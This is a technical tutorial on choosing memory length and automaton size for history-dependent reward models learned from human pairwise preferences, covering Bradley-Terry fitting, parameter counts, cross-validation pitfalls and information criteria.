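# Choosing memory length and automaton size for history-dependent reward models

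## Reward models with memory and how their size is counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number for each step, and somebody has to supply the rule that produces it. In a video game, the score is often good enough. But nobody has a satisfactory formula for making a robot walk without lurching or a car drive considerately, and an agent trained on an unsatisfactory formula tends to exploit its flaws. Reward modeling instead estimates the reward function from human choices. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior and choose the better clip in each pair, and a program then looks for a reward function under which those choices would have been likely.

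Most reward models score each step on its own, but a person watching a clip may judge the end differently because of what came before. Researchers have therefore built reward models with memory, and anyone building one has to decide how much memory to give it. A model with too little memory cannot represent what people wanted, while one with too much can fit chance patterns in a few hundred choices as if they were preferences.

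### From choices to rewards

A segment is a stretch of a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A state describes the environment at one step. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used segments of 100 steps, which play as a three-second video. A labeler (a person, or a program standing in for one) looks at two segments and picks the better one. The two segments and the label make one comparison.

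The usual link between labels and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the total reward of segment A, the sum of the rewards of its steps. Then

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference R(A) − R(B). The chance that the labeler prefers A is 0.5 if the totals are equal, 0.73 if A is ahead by 1, and 0.993 if A is ahead by 5. The model therefore allows for labelers' mistakes, which are most likely when the two totals are close.

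Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice, programs minimize the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred, averaged over the comparisons. If a model gives segment A a 0.73 chance of being chosen, the loss on that comparison is 0.31 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the labeler chooses A and 1.31 nats when the labeler chooses B. A model that assigns one half to everything has a loss of 0.693 on every comparison, so a useful model has to get below that. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this the prevalent approach. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still starts from the same probability and loss, then adds the labelers' reasons to the data.

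The formula does not specify how the reward for each step is determined. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, while a history-dependent reward also depends on earlier steps. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines the reward as a function of the whole trajectory so far, and treats the Markov case as the special case where two trajectories that end in the same transition always receive the same reward.

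### The key and the treasure

A clear example of a reward that needs memory is a task called Key, which Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) designed along with four others in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. An agent moves around a square with sides of length 1. Each move shifts it by 0.1, with some random noise, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A rectangle near the bottom of the square (0.4 to 0.6 across, 0.1 to 0.3 up) holds the key, and a rectangle directly above it (0.7 to 0.9 up) holds the treasure. Each step in the treasure rectangle earns 1 if the agent has already visited the key and 0 otherwise.

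The state in this task is the agent's two coordinates and doesn't record whether it has the key. The correct reward for taking the same action at the same spot in the treasure can therefore differ, so no function of state and action can always predict it. Early and colleagues fitted such a function as a baseline. Its mean squared error in predicting a trajectory's total reward was 7.76, while their three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The labels in this experiment were the total rewards, supplied by a program. A total contains far more information than a choice between two segments, so we can't infer from these errors how well the same models would do on comparisons.

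Agents moving at random produced the trajectories, which were then filtered so that the agent never collected the key in a quarter of them, collected the key but did not reach the treasure in another quarter, and reached the treasure with the key in the remaining half. Without the filter, random movement might produce few visits to the treasure with the key, and no fitting method can discover that the key matters from trajectories that hardly ever combine the two.

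Early and colleagues give two explanations for why a person's judgment might depend on history. The memory may stand for something in the environment that the labeler can see but the state leaves out, like the key. Or it may stand for something in the labeler, such as a mood soured by earlier events or the tendency to judge an experience mostly by its peak and its end. As they point out, the two explanations are mathematically the same problem, so a good fit doesn't show which is right. The first explanation resembles problems where the agent observes only part of the state. For such problems, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model by computing each segment's features from beliefs about the hidden state, which the agent has to build up from its past observations.

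### Three ways to store the past

Early and colleagues write a history-dependent reward in a form that covers most of the designs in use. Next to the state s and the action a there is a memory h. At each step a rule δ updates it, and the reward may use the updated value:

h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t)), reward at step t = R(s(t), a(t), h(t+1))

The memory starts from a fixed value h(0). If h can take only one value, it carries no information and the reward is Markov. Economic theory uses memory in the same way. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), preferences have a memory component, which has only one element for standard models such as discounted expected utility. The kinds of memory differ in what h is.

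With a window, h is a copy of the last k steps, where k is the number of past steps the reward may use in addition to the current one. A Markov reward has k = 0. Windows are common in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues report that when the agent has only screen images, researchers conventionally give the reward model a short sequence of frames, because a single frame does not show, for instance, which way a ball is moving.

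With a recurrent state, h is a vector of d real numbers, and a neural network computes the new vector from the old one and the current step. The usual network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which gates control how much of the old vector is kept at each update. Training determines what the numbers represent, and they may encode more information than the reward requires. In the Key task, for example, one of the LSTM models of Early and colleagues learned to distinguish having the key from not having it, but it also sorted its memory by the agent's horizontal position, which reflected the two zones where episodes start.

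A reward machine is a finite automaton, and h is its current state. At every step it reads an event label (key, treasure, nothing), moves to its next state, and outputs a reward for the transition. Xu and colleagues define its size as the number of states, Q. Their example is a car that must stop exactly once at each intersection on an ordinary road and must not stop on a priority road. The machine's states record which kind of road the car is on and whether it has already stopped. A machine with Q = 1 is a Markov reward over event labels, which is slightly less expressive than a Markov reward over full states because it depends only on the label.

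Preference Transformer fits the scheme less well. Its reward for a step depends on every step in the segment up to that one, which amounts to a window as long as the segment. It then multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the whole segment, so a step can count for more because of what happens after it. A memory of past steps cannot reproduce this effect.

In any of these designs, the memory has to begin afresh at the first step of each segment used for comparisons, even if the agent picked up the key a minute earlier, because a labeler who sees a three-second clip has no evidence of what happened before it. The agent that later trains on the reward also needs the memory, or it faces rewards that change for no reason it can observe. Early and colleagues append h to the state that the agent receives. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision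 Processes* (2025) tests agents on tasks that give a reward only when a whole sequence is completed. One method in that comparison, QRM, learns a value for every action in each pairing of environment state and machine state, so doubling Q doubles the number of values it has to learn. Many reward models with memory are used without giving the agent that memory. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, object that combining a history-dependent reward with an ordinary learning algorithm is theoretically inconsistent.

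### Where a window fails

Take a window of length k and let the treasure come k + 1 steps after the key. The window at the treasure step then begins just after the key, so the treasure step receives the same score with the key as without it. It would be natural to conclude that the model cannot prefer the segment with the key. In fact it can, by assigning some reward to the key itself. To see the failure one needs four segments, all with k empty steps in the middle:

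| Segment | First step | Last step | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | key | treasure | 1 |
| B | nothing | treasure | 0 |
| C | key | nothing | 0 |
| D | nothing | nothing | 0 |

Only the windows of the first k + 1 steps include the first step, and over those steps A is identical to C, and B to D. The last step has the same window in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. So R(A) − R(B) = R(C) − R(D) for every window model of length k, whatever its reward values. A Bradley-Terry labeler with the true reward chooses A over B 73% of the time and C over D 50% of the time. The window model has to give both pairs the same probability, and if the data contain equal numbers of each, its best fit is 61.6% for both.

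The failure of a window that is too short is therefore easy to miss. The window model rewards the agent for fetching the key, gets the comparison of A with B roughly right, and is wrong only when the agent fetches a key and never uses it. Although it misses the rule altogether, its log loss is only slightly higher than that of the true reward. On an equal mixture of the two comparisons, the expected loss is 0.638 nats per comparison for the true reward and 0.666 for the best window model. Without segments like C and D in the data, there would be no gap.

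A two-state machine avoids this problem because its reward does not depend on the number of steps between key and treasure. It starts in the state "no key" and moves to the state "key" when it reads the label key. Every other label leaves its state unchanged. It gives a reward of 1 for treasure in the state "key" and 0 for everything else.

In the actual Key task, the two rectangles are only 0.4 apart, about four moves, so a window of about five steps covers the agent's arrival at the treasure. It is too short for later rewards, because the agent is rewarded at every step it spends in the treasure. An agent that takes the key at step 10 and then stays in the treasure until step 100 receives its last reward 90 steps after taking the key, when a window of five contains only steps in the treasure.

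A window model is an automaton whose state is the list of the last k labels. With four possible labels, it has up to 4^k states: 4 for k = 1, 16 for k = 2 and 1,024 for k = 5. A window of 90 would have more than 10^54 states to record whether the agent has the key, which the two-state machine also records. The advantage of a window model is that its transitions are known beforehand, since each new list is the old one with the oldest label dropped and the newest added. A reward machine's transitions must be learned from data.

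### Counting parameters on an invented data set

A small invented example makes exact counts easier. In it, a labeler has made 1,000 comparisons between segments that all have the same length, and a detector has reduced every step to one of four event labels: key, treasure, trap or nothing. If a window reaches back past the start of a segment, the missing steps count as "nothing".

A window model is a table with one reward value for each combination of current label and remembered labels. It has 4 values for k = 0, 16 for k = 1 and 64 for k = 2. A machine has one reward value for each pair of state and label, which gives 8 for Q = 2 and 12 for Q = 3. It also has a next state for each pair, which adds 8 choices between two states or 12 choices among three.

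The count of free parameters for each model is one less than its number of reward values, because one value can be set to zero without losing anything. Hejna and Sadigh point out that adding a constant to all rewards leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. This holds when the two segments have the same length, since both totals then change by the same amount. Changing the overall scale does affect the probabilities. Doubling every reward doubles the difference between the totals and makes the predicted choices less random, so the size of the rewards also expresses how reliable the labeler is. Some versions of the model give the labeler a separate reliability coefficient, but according to Kaufmann and colleagues it cannot be identified without a calibration reward, so it adds nothing to the count here.

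| Model | States of the memory | Reward values | Free reward values | Transition choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window k = 0 (same as Q = 1) | 1 | 4 | 3 | none |
| Window k = 1 | 4 | 16 | 15 | none |
| Window k = 2 | 16 | 64 | 63 | none |
| Machine Q = 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 two-way |
| Machine Q = 3 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 12 three-way |

Subtracting one is right for almost every machine. An exception is a machine that switches between two states at every step regardless of the label. All segments of the same length then spend the same number of steps in any given state, so a second constant cannot be identified.

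The last column is awkward because reward values vary continuously, while each transition is a choice among a few states. Eight two-way choices give 256 possible transition tables, and twelve three-way choices give 531,441. Some of these tables are equivalent. For example, 16 of the 256 never leave the first state, so they all amount to a Markov reward. Even so, a program that fits a three-state machine searches a very large set of candidates and keeps the best, and the count of 11 free values does not account for that search.

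For an LSTM with an input of m numbers and a state of d numbers, the count is

4(d(m + d) + d)

The 4 stands for the network's four blocks: three gates and the block that proposes new content. Each block takes the m inputs and the d numbers of the old state and produces d numbers, using d(m + d) weights and d offsets. If the input is four numbers, one for each event label, the four blocks together have 24 parameters for d = 1, 56 for d = 2 and 1,344 for d = 16. Turning the state into a reward takes another d weights. An LSTM with a two-number state therefore has 58 parameters, close to the 63 of the window with k = 2, and one with a sixteen-number state has more parameters than the data set has comparisons.

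However, models with similar parameter counts can have very different memories. Another task by Early and colleagues, Charger, replaces the key with a charging zone. Each step in the zone raises the charge by 0.02, up to a maximum of 1, and the reward for the treasure depends on the charge. The charge has 51 possible levels, so an exact reward machine needs 51 states, with 51 reward values for every label. An LSTM can store the charge as a single real number, and the LSTM models with two-number states predicted Charger's rewards closely. Whether 51 states or two real numbers is the larger memory depends on the measure. The choice of measure also matters for the Key task, where two states are enough but a window of 90 is hardly sufficient.

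### How researchers have set the size

Early and colleagues gave every LSTM in their experiments a two-dimensional state. They call the size of the state an important design decision, but it was easy for them because they had written the tasks and knew "a priori" that two dimensions would suffice. Two dimensions also let them plot what the models had stored. They found the remaining training settings by a small amount of trial and error. These choices are acceptable in experiments with known answers, but they give no procedure to someone who has only labels from people.

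Kim and colleagues collected between 100 and 1,000 human comparisons per task. Their transformer has one causal layer with four attention heads. They kept it small to make training and evaluation fast, and say that more layers and more training could improve it. As a baseline, they adapted the LSTM of Early and colleagues to learn from comparisons and doubled its hidden dimensions to match their own model.

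Hejna and Sadigh then compared methods on sets of 100 or 500 human comparisons from the same source. They listed 2,942,218 parameters for Preference Transformer, 508,746 for the LSTM and 348,426 for a Markov network. These totals include the networks that learn the agent's behavior, which are unrelated to the labels. Their own method has no reward network and uses 278,537 parameters, so subtracting that figure from each total gives the size of the reward model alone.

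| Reward model | Listed total | Reward model alone | Parameters per comparison, with 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov network | 348,426 | 69,889 | 140 |
| LSTM | 508,746 | 230,209 | 460 |
| Preference Transformer | 2,942,218 | 2,663,681 | 5,327 |

The Markov network's parameter count, found by subtraction, matches a direct calculation. A network with 14 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has exactly 69,889 parameters, and 14 is the combined number of state and action values for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used in the tests. The LSTM has a little over three times as many parameters as the Markov network, and the transformer has about 38 times as many.

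Even the model without memory has 140 parameters for each comparison, so a large parameter count does not indicate memory. The total is also not a measure of how much of a network is memory. In the Key experiments, the LSTM layer took 32 numbers as input and held 2, which by the formula above makes 280 parameters, while two of the ordinary layers before it had 3,136 between them. Enlarging those layers raises the count considerably without adding memory. Networks of this kind are also restrained by methods such as early stopping, dropout (switching off random units during training) and penalties on large weights, which keep them much less flexible than their parameters would allow. A parameter count is therefore a fair measure of flexibility for the small tables of the invented data set, but only a loose one for these networks.

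Reward models with memory also need more labeled data, which their parameter count does not measure. Hejna and Sadigh got many training examples from each label by sampling random 64-step sub-sections of 100-step segments during training. They note that this technique does not apply to history-dependent models. In the Key task, for example, a sub-section that omits the first 20 steps may omit the key, so the treasure appears to give reward for no reason.

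### Why a better fit settles nothing

Suppose the builder of a reward model tries window lengths k = 0, 1 and 2 on the 1,000 invented comparisons and finds that the log loss on those comparisons falls each time. The loss of the best table could not have risen, because a table for k = 1 can hold the same four values whatever the remembered label was, which makes it equivalent to a table for k = 0. The same holds for a machine with one more state, which it may never enter, and for an LSTM with one more number in its state, which may be given no weight.

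The guarantee covers the best possible fit of each size, which training does not always find. On their hardest task, an adapted lunar lander, Early and colleagues saw many training runs stall at the same poor solution, and they reported results for the best five of ten models. For machines, Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether a machine with at most a given number of states agrees with a set of recorded rewards is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. A larger memory can therefore fit worse in practice, but this is a failure of the search and not evidence against the larger memory. The guarantee also does not hold between families. The two-state Key machine is not a special case of any short window, and a table for k = 1 is in general a four-state machine, so either may fit better.

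Within a family, though, larger models fit the training comparisons better even when the labels don't depend on the past. The 63 free values of the table for k = 2 can reproduce any labels on 63 comparisons, even coin flips, provided that no comparison's event counts are a linear combination of the others'. On 1,000 comparisons, the same table can't reproduce every possible set of labels, but it will still fit some of the labeler's mistakes. A network with 230,209 parameters is large enough to fit every mistake in 500 comparisons. Models with memory would therefore fit better than models without it even if the labeler cared only about the current step, so a better fit doesn't show that the labeler's choices depended on the past.

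## Judging memory by predictions on unseen comparisons

Fitting a labeler's mistakes doesn't help a model predict new comparisons, where the labeler makes different mistakes. The builder can set some comparisons aside, fit each candidate model to the rest, and compute its log loss on the ones set aside. Unlike the training loss, this held-out log loss can rise as the memory grows. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces the idea of testing a model on held-out data back to psychology in the early 1930s. The method works if the held-out data are independent of the training data and come from the same distribution.

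### Cross-validation for each kind of memory

Setting aside 200 of 1,000 comparisons leaves fewer for fitting, and the result depends on which 200 they are. K-fold cross-validation gives every comparison a turn in the held-out part. (The capital K is the number of parts, or folds, and has nothing to do with the window length k.) With five folds, a builder would choose the window length for the invented data set like this:

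1. Divide the 1,000 comparisons at random into five folds of 200.
2. Fit the tables for k = 0, 1 and 2 to folds 2 to 5, and compute the average log loss of each table on fold 1.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds held out, which makes 15 fits in all.
4. Average each window length's five losses, choose a length, and refit its table to all 1,000 comparisons.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented too):

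| Held-out fold | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.577 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0.639 | 0.637 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.622 | 0.603 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 0.602 | 0.592 | 0.620 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.631 |

The table for k = 2 has the lowest training loss and the highest held-out loss. Arlot and Celisse explain why with a formula for losses of this type, in which a model with D free parameters fitted to n data points has an expected loss about D/(2n) above that of the best model of its size. With 800 training comparisons, the 12 extra values for k = 1 add about 0.0075 nats per comparison, and the 60 extra values for k = 2 add about 0.0375. A longer window lowers held-out loss only if it improves the predictions by more than this. In the invented results, k = 1 beats k = 0 by 0.008 even with the added loss, so with unlimited labels its advantage would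 be about twice as large.

For a recurrent state, the builder replaces the three window lengths with a list of sizes, such as d = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. LSTM training starts from random weights, and some runs stall, so each fold needs several runs per size. The builder should choose among these runs by training loss or average them all, because choosing by held-out loss would use the held-out labels for fitting.

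Reward machines need more care, because fitting one includes a search for the transition table. The search must be rerun in every fold, using only the training comparisons. Five folds may then produce five different two-state machines, so the average loss measures the performance of the search at Q = 2 rather than of any one machine. Finding the best table once on all 1,000 comparisons and refitting only the reward values in each fold would be quicker, but the held-out labels would then have helped to pick one table out of 531,441 for Q = 3. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, describe the same shortcut in genetics, where researchers chose the informative genes on all the data and cross-validated only the rest of the method. The estimated error was close to zero even when the groups did not really differ.

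### Why accuracy is too coarse

Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model favors the segment that the labeler chose, is easier to explain than log loss but noisier as a guide to size. With 200 held-out comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), about 3 percentage points, so a real improvement of one or two points is hard to detect. Since both models are tested on the same comparisons, the builder can look only at those where they disagree. But if the models favor opposite segments in 10 of the 200 comparisons, only those ten labels determine which model is more accurate.

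Accuracy sometimes can't separate two models. In the example with the four segments, the true reward and the best window model both favor A over B, and the choice between C and D is a coin flip that no model can predict. The two models therefore have the same expected accuracy, 61.6%, on any number of comparisons. Their log losses differ by 0.028 nats because log loss also depends on how confident each prediction is.

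Log loss is sensitive to labeling mistakes. If a model gives one segment a reward 5 higher than the other's and the labeler chooses the lower-reward segment, that label has a loss of about 5 nats and adds 0.025 to the average over 200 comparisons. Because an inattentive labeler can make such a mistake however far apart the two rewards are, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumes a constant chance of error. If labelers answer at random 10% of the time, every label has a probability of at least 5%, and no label's loss can exceed 3 nats.

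### How many comparisons a verdict needs

For each held-out comparison, subtract the larger model's loss from the smaller model's. The average of these differences estimates the gain from memory. Write δ for the true gain and σ for the standard deviation of the differences. To detect the gain with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the builder needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

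held-out comparisons. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this is 56² = 3,136.

A σ of 0.2 is realistic for the invented data set. If the labels don't depend on the past, the variance of the differences is roughly the number of extra parameters divided by the number of training comparisons. This gives a σ of about 0.12 for k = 1 against k = 0 and 0.27 for k = 2 against k = 0.

The next table shows what we can conclude from data sets of 100 to 1,000 comparisons, the sizes Kim and colleagues used, if σ is 0.2 and cross-validation gives every comparison a held-out loss.

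| Held-out comparisons | Standard error of the gain | Chance of detecting a gain of 0.01 | Smallest gain detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 7% | 0.056 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 11% | 0.040 |
| 500 | 0.009 | 20% | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 35% | 0.018 |
| 3,136 | 0.004 | 80% | 0.010 |

Larger effects need fewer labels. In the four-segment example, the gain δ is 0.028 and σ is 0.235, so about 530 held-out comparisons are enough. The larger model is exactly right in this example, which is the most favorable case. The gain is then about half the variance of the differences, so the formula reduces to roughly 16/δ. Even then, a gain of 0.01 would take about 1,600 comparisons. Fitted models need more because their estimation errors increase the variance and reduce the gain.

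These figures are also optimistic for cross-validation because they treat the differences as independent. Any two of the five training sets share most of their comparisons, so the losses in different folds are correlated. *Cross-validation* (2021) found that the usual confidence intervals for prediction error can miss the true value two to three times as often as they should. Most data sets of human comparisons are therefore too small to reveal a modest dependence on history, and a tie between k = 0 and k = 1 on 500 comparisons is weak evidence that the labelers ignored the past.

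### Leaks that favor memory

Comparisons between segments are often not independent. For example, two 100-step segments cut from one episode, starting at steps 0 and 20, share 80 steps. If one is in the training data and the other is held out, a network that reads the whole history can link the shared positions to the label they had in training. A table with three free values is too small to do this. The network's held-out loss falls, even though it has learned nothing about how the past affects judgments.

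Even when two segments from the same episode don't overlap, the agent's distinctive way of moving may identify the episode. If each labeler judged a different batch of episodes, the model can also infer the batch from the history, and therefore which labeler's preferences it should predict.

Doubling the data can cause a leak that is easy to overlook. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) both add a mirror image of every comparison, with the two segments swapped and the label reversed, so that the order of the segments has no effect. This is harmless if the builder splits the data first, but if the doubling comes first, a random split puts the mirror images of many training comparisons into the held-out part.

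Statisticians have met this problem in other data. Arlot and Celisse report a proof that cross-validation overfits when neighboring observations are positively correlated, and the usual remedy is to leave a gap between the training and held-out observations. For segments, a cleaner remedy is to put whole trajectories on one side of the split, but this discards many comparisons if the segments were already paired at random. With a fifth of the trajectories held out, only 4% of the pairs have both segments in the held-out part and 64% have both in the training part. The remaining 32% have one segment in each part and must be discarded. Five folds would then give held-out losses for only about 200 of the 1,000 comparisons. The builder can avoid discarding comparisons by dividing the trajectories into five groups before collecting any labels and pairing segments only within a group.

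Likewise, all of one labeler's answers belong on one side of the split. One person's answers also resemble each other, which lowers the effective number of comparisons. If each person makes 50 comparisons and the differences in loss have a correlation of 0.05 within a person, the required number of comparisons rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, from about 3,100 to over 10,000. With only one labeler, we cannot test whether the memory carries over to other people.

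Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested models on new people. Wang took 876 corrections that 120 participants had made while supervising a robot arm and turned them into pairwise preferences between stretches or moments of the robot's behavior. Wang first chose the settings, including a decay factor for a model that forecasts the next correction from the last 100 time steps. The decay factor acts as a memory setting because smaller values give the distant past less weight. For most models, using no decay gave the lowest error or close to it. With the settings fixed, Wang compared six models, then repeated the comparison with each participant's corrections in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Most of the models did about as well on new people, but one became significantly worse at inferring the person's goal and another at forecasting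 corrections. These drops would not have shown up under a split by trajectory alone.

However, the separation is incomplete. Wang describes no separate corrections for the final comparison, so the settings probably depend partly on the same 120 people who count as new in the last test.

### The best of many sizes

If ten memory sizes predict equally well, their measured losses will still differ by chance, and the lowest will probably be below the true value. Varma and Simon point out that if each of K independent measurements is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the lowest is too low is 1 − (1/2)^K. This is 87.5% for three sizes and 99.9% for ten.

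To measure the effect, they generated data sets of 40 samples in two groups, each sample with 6,000 random features unrelated to the group. Any classifier has a true error of 50% on such data. They tuned one setting of a standard classifier by tenfold cross-validation and recorded the cross-validation error at the best value. This error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets.

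The bias matters most when the two sides of a comparison have had different amounts of tuning. Suppose we compare ten LSTM sizes with one Markov network, all equally good, using 200 held-out comparisons with σ = 0.2. If the ten measurements were independent, the lowest measured LSTM loss would be about 0.022 nats below the true loss, more than double the 0.01 gain the builder was looking for. Models fitted to the same data are correlated, so the actual bias is smaller, but it still favors the family with more attempts.

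Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias by repeating the choice of size inside every fold:

1. Hold out one outer fold.
2. On the remaining comparisons, run an ordinary cross-validation and choose a size.
3. Refit that size on the same remaining comparisons and compute its loss on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average.

Nested cross-validation with three sizes and five folds at both levels takes 80 fits. In Varma and Simon's random data, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, slightly too high because each fit used 39 samples instead of 40. For memory, the builder should compare the nested loss with the loss of a model fixed at k = 0 on the same outer folds. The difference estimates how much allowing memory reduces the loss. If the inner loops select k = 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, there is too little data to determine k, whatever the average loss. *Fast Computation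 of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) uses the name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, which runs cross-validation many times to get honest intervals for the prediction error.

### Why the lowest loss tends to pick too much memory

Arlot and Celisse distinguish two purposes of choosing a model: predicting well and identifying the true model. A window one step too long does little harm to prediction, about 0.0075 nats for k = 1 in the invented data set. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) argues that practical problems are often of the second type, such as finding out whether an outcome depends on a certain feature. Whether labelers' choices depend on the past is such a question, and a window one step too long gives the wrong answer.

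Leave-one-out cross-validation, which makes every comparison its own fold, suits only the first purpose. Arlot and Celisse report that Jun Shao proved in 1993 that, when choosing variables in linear regression, it keeps all the relevant ones but goes on selecting too many, however much data there is. This happens because a useless parameter raises the expected held-out loss by about 1/(2n) nats per comparison, which adds up to half a nat over all n comparisons, however large n is. Chance variation in the total is about as large and does not shrink either. In large samples, leave-one-out accepts a useless parameter about 16% of the time, the same rate as AIC, which penalizes parameters directly.

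Holding out more data helps. Shao's remedy is to fit on a share of the data that shrinks toward zero as the data set grows, and to test on the rest. This lowers power, since with only 200 training comparisons the 12 extra values for k = 1 would add 0.03 nats to the loss on each test comparison. *The restricted consistency property of leave-$n_v$-out cross-validation for high-dimensional variable selection* (2013) compared leaving out most of the data with tenfold cross-validation, using one selection method on a leukemia data set. Leaving out most of the data gave models with 8.9 variables on average and a test error of 8.1%, while tenfold cross-validation gave 21.5 variables and 5.9%. Five folds are a reasonable compromise for a few hundred comparisons. Breiman and Spector (1992) found in simulations that five-fold cross-validation chose regression models better than leave-one-out did.

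Another correction keeps the same folds but changes how the builder chooses a model. Under the one-standard-error rule, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) credits to Breiman and colleagues in 1984, the builder takes the simplest model whose average loss is within one standard error of the lowest. In the invented results, k = 1 has the lowest average loss, 0.604, with a standard error of 0.010 over the five folds. The cutoff is therefore 0.614, and the rule selects k = 0, whose average loss is 0.612.

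This may be too strict. Most of that standard error comes from some folds being harder than others, which affects every model alike. Within folds, the differences between k = 0 and k = 1 average 0.008 with a standard error of only 0.004, so k = 1 is ahead by two standard errors. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with five-fold cross-validation, used there to decide how many resonances to fit to nuclear data, a whole-number size like Q. The original rule gave far too few resonances, while a version that allowed for the correlation between models came close to the true density. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives a more rigorous version of the idea. The builder uses the differences between models to form a confidence set of all those whose loss is statistically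 indistinguishable from the lowest, then takes the smallest. This can recover the true model in problems where ordinary K-fold cross-validation fails. With only five differences, a lead of two standard errors is not strong evidence, and a builder who wants to claim that labelers use memory should require a lead of more than one.

### Dependence longer than a segment

No way of splitting the data can test for a dependence longer than the segments. A window of 99 past steps covers everything in a segment of 100 steps, so a model with k = 99 and one with k = 500 make identical predictions on every comparison. Some of the robot data sets that Hejna and Sadigh used have 50-step segments, which limits the testable window to 49 past steps.

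Long windows within the cap are also hard to test. In a segment of 100 steps, a dependence across exactly 90 steps can appear at only ten positions. The agent may run for many more steps than any labeler has seen at once. The builder then has to assume either that the agent's memory should continue after 100 steps or that it should reset, because the held-out loss is the same either way.

### Training time as a second size setting

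A network's flexibility also depends on how long it trains. Training starts from small random weights and changes them a little at each step, so a large network that stops early may have fitted only the broad pattern in the labels, while the same network after many more steps may have fitted the mistakes too. Hejna and Sadigh trained a Markov reward network, which has no memory, for different numbers of steps and then trained an agent on each result. The agents did worse when the reward network had trained for too few or too many steps, a difference due to training time alone.

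A held-out set would show when to stop training, but it uses up labels. Hejna and Sadigh note that many researchers instead stop at a fixed training accuracy, because human comparisons are so hard to collect. That is a poor rule for comparing memories. If the true reward predicts 75% of the labels, a network can reach 90% on the training comparisons only by fitting the labeler's mistakes, and a network with memory has more ways to fit them. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) ends training when the training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* keeps the reward function with the lowest training loss, which is defensible because its reward functions are linear. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found no overfitting with linear rewards but recommends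 a validation set for anything more complex.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* held out 1/e (about 37%) of the data for each reward network. It adjusted the penalty on large weights so that the held-out loss stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss. This controls overfitting, but keeping the losses in that range does not necessarily give the lowest held-out loss for every memory size.

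The builder should therefore choose training time and memory size together in the same cross-validation, for example by recording each network's held-out loss every 1,000 steps and comparing the same step counts for every size, including k = 0. An LSTM may need longer than a Markov network to learn what to store, so a common stopping point could put either at a disadvantage. The weight penalty and dropout rate also need equal tuning across sizes. Hejna and Sadigh's Markov network did far better on many tasks than the one Kim and colleagues had reported, which Hejna and Sadigh attribute to careful tuning and to their sampling of sub-sections. Part of an apparent advantage of memory can thus come from a less carefully tuned Markov baseline.

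## Information criteria and where their assumptions fail

Cross-validation fits each memory size several times, each time on only part of the comparisons. An information criterion needs only one fit per memory size, on all the comparisons, and adds a penalty for free parameters to the training loss. The two best known are AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and BIC (the Bayesian information criterion). *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) groups AIC with cross-validation among the scores that aim at good predictions. BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation of how probable each model is, using less computation.

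### What AIC and BIC estimate

Write L for the total log loss of a fitted model on its n training comparisons and D for its number of free parameters. Then

AIC = 2L + 2D

BIC = 2L + D ln n

Lower scores are better, and the factor of 2 is a convention.

AIC estimates the loss on new comparisons. If the true reward belongs to the family, the fitted reward has a lower training loss than the true one, by D/2 nats on average over the whole data set, because it has adapted to the labeler's mistakes. On n new comparisons, the same adaptation makes its loss higher than the true reward's, also by D/2 nats on average. The training loss L is therefore about D nats too low as a forecast, and AIC corrects it to L + D. Yonekura, Beskos and Singh (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models*, derive the same gap for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen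 state changes at random from step to step and each step yields a measurement that depends on the state. If no reward in the family is right, the gap is no longer exactly D. Takeuchi's 1976 generalization of AIC covers that case, which arises whenever a labeler remembers the key for longer than the window.

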